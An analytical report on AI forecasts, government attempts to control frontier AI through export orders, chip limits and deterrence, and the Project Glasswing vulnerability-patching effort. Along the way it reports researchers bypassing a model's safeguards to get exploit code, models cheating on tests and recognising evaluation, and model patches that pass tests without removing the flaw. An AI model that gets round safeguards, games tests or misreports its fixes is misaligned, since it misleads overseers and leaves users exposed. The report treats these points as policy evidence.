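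Murphy and colleagues' panel was more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Millennium solution came less than two years after the researchers gave their forecast and about 28 years before their median date. The panel's forecast allows for an early success, so it isn't wrong in the same way, but spread evenly over the years, it implies only about a 5% chance by September 2026.

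Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, reasonably expecting a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The episode also shows the limits of forecasting a benchmark. The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025, but the score was little help in predicting what AI would do to open problems nine months later.

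### Errors in the other direction

Some forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile claims, and four of the five it had settled by September predicted events too early. They include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and here the bias is toward forecasts that were too early, because a bold claim with a short deadline soon counts as a miss. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly early. What they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

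Ordinary forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Anyone who now revises every forecast toward faster progress to correct for recent errors is assuming that forecasters will keep underestimating it.

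### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* attaches figures to particular months, which makes the scenario unusually easy to check. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, grades it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, what takes 6.5 months in the scenario takes ten in reality.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that overall result in February 2026. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Software repair progressed more slowly, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, after dropping some of the older predictions. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside grader,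 rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as just emerging or not yet testable.

The AI 2027 team had roughly expected progress to be slower than in its scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication, and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 as the scenario's date because Kokotajlo considered it the most likely single year.

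AI's contribution to speeding up AI research is the most important indicator and the least reliable. In February, the group judged that it was growing at only 17% of the predicted pace. One of the graders said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic to conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures differ somewhat, but a swing from far behind to well ahead within nine months is a reason to distrust both.

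### What has been predictable

Forecasters have done best at predicting steady trends a year or two ahead, such as growth in computing power and in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's 2025 model. The graph that the group originally published contained an error, and task length grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that version.

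Even a good trend becomes less useful with time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for task length at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Suppose somebody extends the slower trend while AI follows the faster one:

| | Expected growth in task length | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 times | 6.5 times |
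| After two years | 11 times | 42 times |

By the end of the second year, the forecast is about 13 months late. Someone planning a decade of investment could tolerate that error, but a government timing a brief slowdown in AI development could miss the dangerous period entirely.

Sudden jumps are even harder to forecast. In April and May 2026, the median expert in the institute's survey expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the trend.

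Forecasts about AI and society have been wrong in both directions. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted about half the revenue AI companies earned and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together and prioritizes acquiring chips by mid-2026, which the group thinks had not happened by August. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, also expected open-source models to fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss. A government that had relied on that prediction would have underestimated how quickly dangerous abilities spread.

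### How far informed forecasters disagree

The November update brought the AI Futures Project's dates sharply forward. All its contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without it. Other forecasts are much later, but many of them concern something else:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
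|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group, reported in November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Ege Erdil, a researcher, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
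| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

Nextgov/FCW reported Sentinel's change in *"I was seriously wrong"*, and Erdil gave his estimates in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

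Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the panel forecast the year when most panelists will agree that such AI exists, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A company could automate its own research well before then. The dates also assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date moves to roughly 2057, based on interpolation between their answers. The panel answered before METR's autumn report on Anthropic, which was the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's revision.

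Different milestones don't fully explain why the forecasts differ, however. The experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of their milestone by 2039. Erdil, one of the more skeptical people in the table, gives the same probability to something at least as dramatic ten years sooner. Erdil and Lifland also disagree about how informative benchmarks are. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that AI will soon replace workers. The scored forecasts are little help in judging who is right, since people with early and late dates for human-level AI were about equally accurate in Epoch AI's survey.

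### What to make of the revisions

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025. In April 2026, his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Skeptics see such swings as a reason to stop relying on dates.

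The August update gives them a good example. The group had used three methods to predict when AI would automate coding, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because their answers were similar. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views. Less than three months later, they concluded that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that had been less than 4%. Their new methods all draw on similar evidence and produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

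Forecasters reply that forecasts should change with new evidence. One that ignored METR's report would have been more consistent but less useful. Revisions are worrying when they were predictable. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to say 50% next month, the forecast should already be higher. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's revisions in both directions look better than the panel's repeated underestimates, though such reversals could also be a sign of overreaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the news from inside Anthropic and OpenAI should have changed people's forecasts months earlier, and that some have now revised too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

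The skeptics are right about single dates, but a range can still support a decision. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million if AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. It is worth buying if the probability of that is above 10%, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both buy it despite their disagreement. Most of the institute's panel probably should not, based on their own figures.

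Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to score. Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume AI is developed as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow AI down and 2027 passes without the predicted advances, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown prevented them.

Better forecasts may come from AI itself. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is more cautious because its human forecasts date from 2024. Alexander also notes that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can answer conditional questions, about what would follow if something else happened. Governments considering a pause need to know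 how it would change the chance of a catastrophe, which is a conditional question.

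## How far AI development can be controlled

Even a perfect forecast of what a pause in AI development would achieve is of little use to a government that can't impose one. In 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all tested how far they could control AI, and the results were very different for finished models, the chips used to train them and abilities that others can copy.

### Withdrawing a finished model

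Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend software. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

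The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

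The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the government withdrew the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers could use Fable 5 again on July 1.

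The government took one of the world's strongest models off the market at once, without any new law. It could because the model ran on servers that an American company controlled, and the company obeyed the order. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

The order looks much less impressive as a way of reducing risk. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but if that conclusion is right, the government was withholding something that attackers could easily get elsewhere. The order also restricted the use of a finished model and set no limit on training the next one, although Anthropic's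 research may have slowed because its foreign employees lost access.

OpenAI also came under government pressure, and first released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. One delay of a few weeks probably wouldn't affect that competition much, but regular delays might.

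Both interventions followed an executive order of June 2. The order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government reportedly finished this framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has seen it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). One writer, who had called the system involuntary licensing from the start, took the two June interventions as confirmation (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026). Licensing could be a strong form of control, but developers can't build safeguards to meet a standard they learn about only after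 release.

### Promises and postponements

The White House has also tried voluntary commitments, which AI companies signed on September 29 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

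The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards, which is a small problem if the standards appear on time. The larger problem is that companies have only promised to meet the deadlines, so missing one breaks no law. The accord doesn't set a speed limit, but it could give a regulator the information needed to enforce one.

The European Union has binding rules on AI but has delayed some of them. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The first of these duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed them to December 2, 2027, and a second group from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

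These duties mostly concern how people use AI, so the delay is weak evidence about whether Europe could stop a dangerous training run. But it shows that a control can weaken without anybody evading it. The same amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images, and that ban began to apply within about four months. Legislators seem to find it easier to ban one clearly harmful product quickly than to impose broad duties on an industry that isn't ready for them.

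### Chips that slip through

Physical goods are easier to control than software, which is why many proposals focus on advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping chips from terrorists and other rogue actors by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building in features that report a chip's location.

Existing export controls on AI chips do not stop smuggling. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is a sign of how poorly governments can track the trade.

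How much smuggling matters depends on who ends up with the chips. At the rate Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 117 days on 10,000 H100s and more than three years on 1,000. A criminal group would struggle to gather, connect and power 10,000 chips unnoticed. A company in China doesn't have to hide its data center from the Chinese government, so it can gather smuggled chips fairly openly. Smuggling therefore undermines American export controls much more than it would undermine a limit that both governments wanted to enforce.

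### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also catch up without the leader's chips or weights. In distillation, it sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner can ban suspicious accounts, but the questions may look like those of ordinary customers, and the developer can spread them over many accounts.

On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train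 home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If China's progress depends mainly on distillation, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, as Lifland and colleagues expect. If distillation plays only a minor role, Chinese developers could keep advancing on their own, and an American pause would give up more of the lead. Either way, distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it makes a lead hard to keep but is much less help to a developer trying to go beyond the frontier.

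Open-weight models make copying unnecessary. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the US federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models.

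### How quickly a controlled ability gets cheaper

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, and governments want to stop anyone else from reaching it. The table again assumes that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. It also uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100 and assumes that a second developer is willing to train for 100 days.

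| Years after the first model | Operations needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | $370 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,900 | $120 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | $41 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 430 | $14 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 140 | $4.5 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 48 | $1.5 million |

Based on Scher and colleagues' estimates of what intelligence agencies can detect, the necessary cluster would be fairly easy to find at first, but detection would become uncertain in about two years. In a little over four years, the cluster would shrink to fewer than 100 chips and could be quite difficult to find.

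The threefold rate roughly fits the falling cost of matching GPT-3. But it could be too fast for small developers, who may not benefit from improvements that only work at large scale. If the required computation halved each year, the cluster would still have about 365 chips after five years. The table's rate could instead be too slow, because it leaves out distillation and cheaper chips.

It leaves out the quickest route, which is to wait for someone to publish a model with the same ability. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, as they are in hacking, training costs will protect the public for years only in fields where nobody releases such a model. This is the practical difficulty with the fixed-capability targets that Toner criticizes.

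### Threatening to sabotage a rival

No government can unilaterally send inspectors into a rival's data centers, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it could threaten to disable those data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacked because the other could destroy it in return.

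The argument for deterrence is that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, and a controlled one may allow the rival to dominate everyone else. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, and rivals who expected this would not rush to build superintelligence.

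The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but they also think defense is impractical, since nobody can currently protect data centers above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave them vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

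Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the same AI abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They say the threat of sabotage already exists and does not depend on a treaty. Governments could make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, putting data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves ordinary customers.

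Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is neither credible nor safe. In Mazarr's view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other in a state close to paranoia. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence by relying on both sides being ready to strike first. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, because the other could still retaliate.

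The objection about thresholds is convincing. Even with its access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the acceleration there only within a wide range, and a foreign spy would usually know less. Covert sabotage can also fail as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but a developer who mistakes the attack for a bug won't be deterred.

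Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make society more resilient. This plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps. Mazarr's essay predates the autumn's evidence that AI is accelerating AI research, and that evidence makes a sudden advance easier to imagine. One can accept the criticism of MAIM and still doubt that reassurance would last if one side pulled quickly ahead.

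A country might attack because it fears a rival's AI, even if the danger is unreal. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several essays on this risk. James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, since the attacker could never test the plan and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so they may still attack if they think a rival is about to make their nuclear weapons useless.

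### What Washington and Beijing have said

In his September essay calling for pacing, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, so Beijing had little reason to treat the proposal as neutral. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

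The reply the next day was more constructive. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited a new version of China's AI safety framework. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance and said that no single country or company could solve the problem. These statements neither committed China to slowing down nor ruled it out. President Trump ruled out slowing down, according to the TechRadar feature *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

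Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts still considered it important. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

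Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

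No announced agreement limits what either country may train. The incident channel could still be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, since the victim might otherwise blame the first country's government. But a halt would require joint inspections, which go far beyond such a channel, and neither leader has publicly asked for them.

### Chips, uranium and inspectors

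Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could enforce rules about nuclear technology. The comparison is fairly good, since both are physical goods that very few suppliers can make usable for the most dangerous projects. A large training run also needs a building full of chips, a lot of electricity and a way to remove the heat, all of which help intelligence agencies find it.

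Inspectors who find a data center still have to work out what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this puts AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear programs have distinctive infrastructure, but civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look closely at a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example by using distinct hardware. That would help armies trust each other, but it wouldn't reveal a dangerous training run at an ordinary company.

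Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could do some of the inspecting. A program would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the owner was following the rules, so that no human learned any secrets. They call the idea speculative, and it would require models that both governments trust. Current models sometimes cheat on tests and recognize when someone is evaluating them, so it isn't yet clear that governments could trust them to do this.

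Verification would also conflict with the advice to protect AI from attack. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI system. Those steps would make a first strike less tempting but would also make it harder for China to confirm that the United States was keeping an agreement. Governments could probably harden data centers and still allow inspections, but inspectors can't easily count the chips in data centers that are hidden from them.

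Inspectors would miss some chips. If they found 98.5% of them, as the AI Futures Project expects, they would miss 15,000 of every million H100s. Anyone who could bring those chips together unnoticed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 78 days. This might be tolerable if an agreement set its limit far below the dangerous level, but it would be much riskier if one hidden run of today's size were enough to reach that level.

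The comparison with uranium fails once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original untouched, so nothing goes missing as it does when uranium is stolen. The drive also doesn't give off radiation that detectors can pick up, as uranium does. A better bomb design may save some uranium, but better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a comparable model by two thirds every year.

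### What governments can hold back

The largest training runs are the best target for control. Few companies can afford them, the chips come from a narrow supply chain, and the June episode suggests that the American government could stop a domestic company quickly. Doing the same across borders would require China's agreement and inspections that nobody has tried on this scale.

That control would last only while dangerous models needed very large training runs. They may already need less computation than lawmakers assumed, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Proposals for a full halt would also restrict research and the release of open weights, which could extend the period of control. Nobody has good evidence on how long the extension would be, and both restrictions are harder to enforce than a limit on large data centers.

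Once a model with a given level of ability is widely available, it is probably impossible to keep that ability from everyone indefinitely. Doing so would require every copy to stay secret and every later, cheaper way of reaching the same result to fail. Governments might delay access by months or a few years, or longer if the model's weights stay secure.

If no AI has reached a capability, developers can't acquire it by stealing a model's weights or training on its answers, so only general progress in algorithms and chips brings it closer. An agreement not to build superintelligence therefore has better prospects than an attempt to confine it to a few responsible owners once it exists, even though the agreement would be much harder to negotiate.

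## Whether society can adapt in time

If governments can delay access to a dangerous ability by only months or a few years, adapting works only if defenders finish within that time, known as the adaptation buffer. The best evidence on how long the buffer lasts and how long defense takes comes from hacking. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and in April 2026 Anthropic held back a model to give defenders a head start.

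### How long the buffer lasts

One way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to find the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and count the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method in July 2026 and found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

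CAISI, the US government's testing center, compared one of the same models with American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported the lag on an index of hacking tests. The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
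|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated attack on a company | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3, index of hacking tests | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, new simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months until the weights came out |

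Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. AISI designed its own tests, so this problem probably affects its figures less.

Once an ability reaches open-weight models, it is also cheap to use. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the testing.

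### How long defenses take

Software companies can fix flaws quickly. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by Anthropic's model take two weeks on average to patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to install the update.

Laws take much longer. California's act on frontier models took effect about a year after its introduction in January 2025. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators have since postponed some of its duties.

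Covid-19 vaccines are the best case for a medical countermeasure, since governments spent enormous sums and researchers had worked on related viruses for years. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely used vaccine that December. Worldwide, vaccinations reached a billion doses in April 2021, about one for every eight people.

| Defense | Time taken | Within 4 to 7 months? |
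|---|---|---|
| Patch a serious software flaw | 2 weeks on average | Yes |
| Patch it and give users time to update | About 2 months | Yes |
| Pass the Californian act and bring it into force | About 12 months | No |
| Bring the EU's AI Act into force | 39 months | No |
| Authorize a Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | No |
| Give a billion doses | 15 months | No |

The vaccine figures are only loosely comparable, because AISI's lag applies to hacking and the lag in biology could differ. Work on a vaccine for a new virus also can't start until somebody has identified the virus, which may be after an attack. That strengthens Toner's case for general measures such as stockpiling protective equipment.

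A "no" in the table means the defense is too slow if work starts when the closed model appears. The California act took effect three months before Anthropic announced its restricted model, because legislators had acted on an earlier warning.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

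Within weeks, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. An older Claude model had helped the Firefox team fix 22 security flaws in an earlier version of the browser. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to both better models and Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them.

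Mozilla controls its code and has paid staff to repair it. Much of the world's shared software is open source, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and has published running totals. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the first of these in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
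| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. The two-week average is consistent with this if it covers only patched flaws, since it then leaves out the slow cases.

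The backlog overstates the danger somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also doesn't notice every patch, so the backlog includes some flaws that have already been fixed.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and notes that attackers are known to have exploited just two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has yet reported to a maintainer, so maintainers can hardly be expected to have fixed them. The 217 includes only fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, which omits partners' repairs to their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*,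 2026). The low number of known attacks could mean that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that few attackers had the means to exploit them.

Outsiders can't settle this while the details are secret. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Some secrecy is unavoidable because a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

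Anthropic agrees that repair is the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly, and in June it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October it launched a scanner that projects can opt into. VulnCheck objects that maintainers still have to check the scanner's results themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged the other nine.

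AI could write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two frontier models to repair six complex flaws and found that they seldom succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and the flaws were difficult, and stronger models have come out since. But a bad patch can do more harm than a late one, because people think the flaw is fixed and stop looking for it.

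### How soon others caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, matched an early version of that model on many hacking tests. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. By August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was close to the best American models on two hacking benchmarks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), although Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. The article also reports that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

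Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. Since the model performs about as well as Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, the head start over people using open-weight models lasted about seven months. That was long enough for companies like Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but not for volunteer projects, where most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

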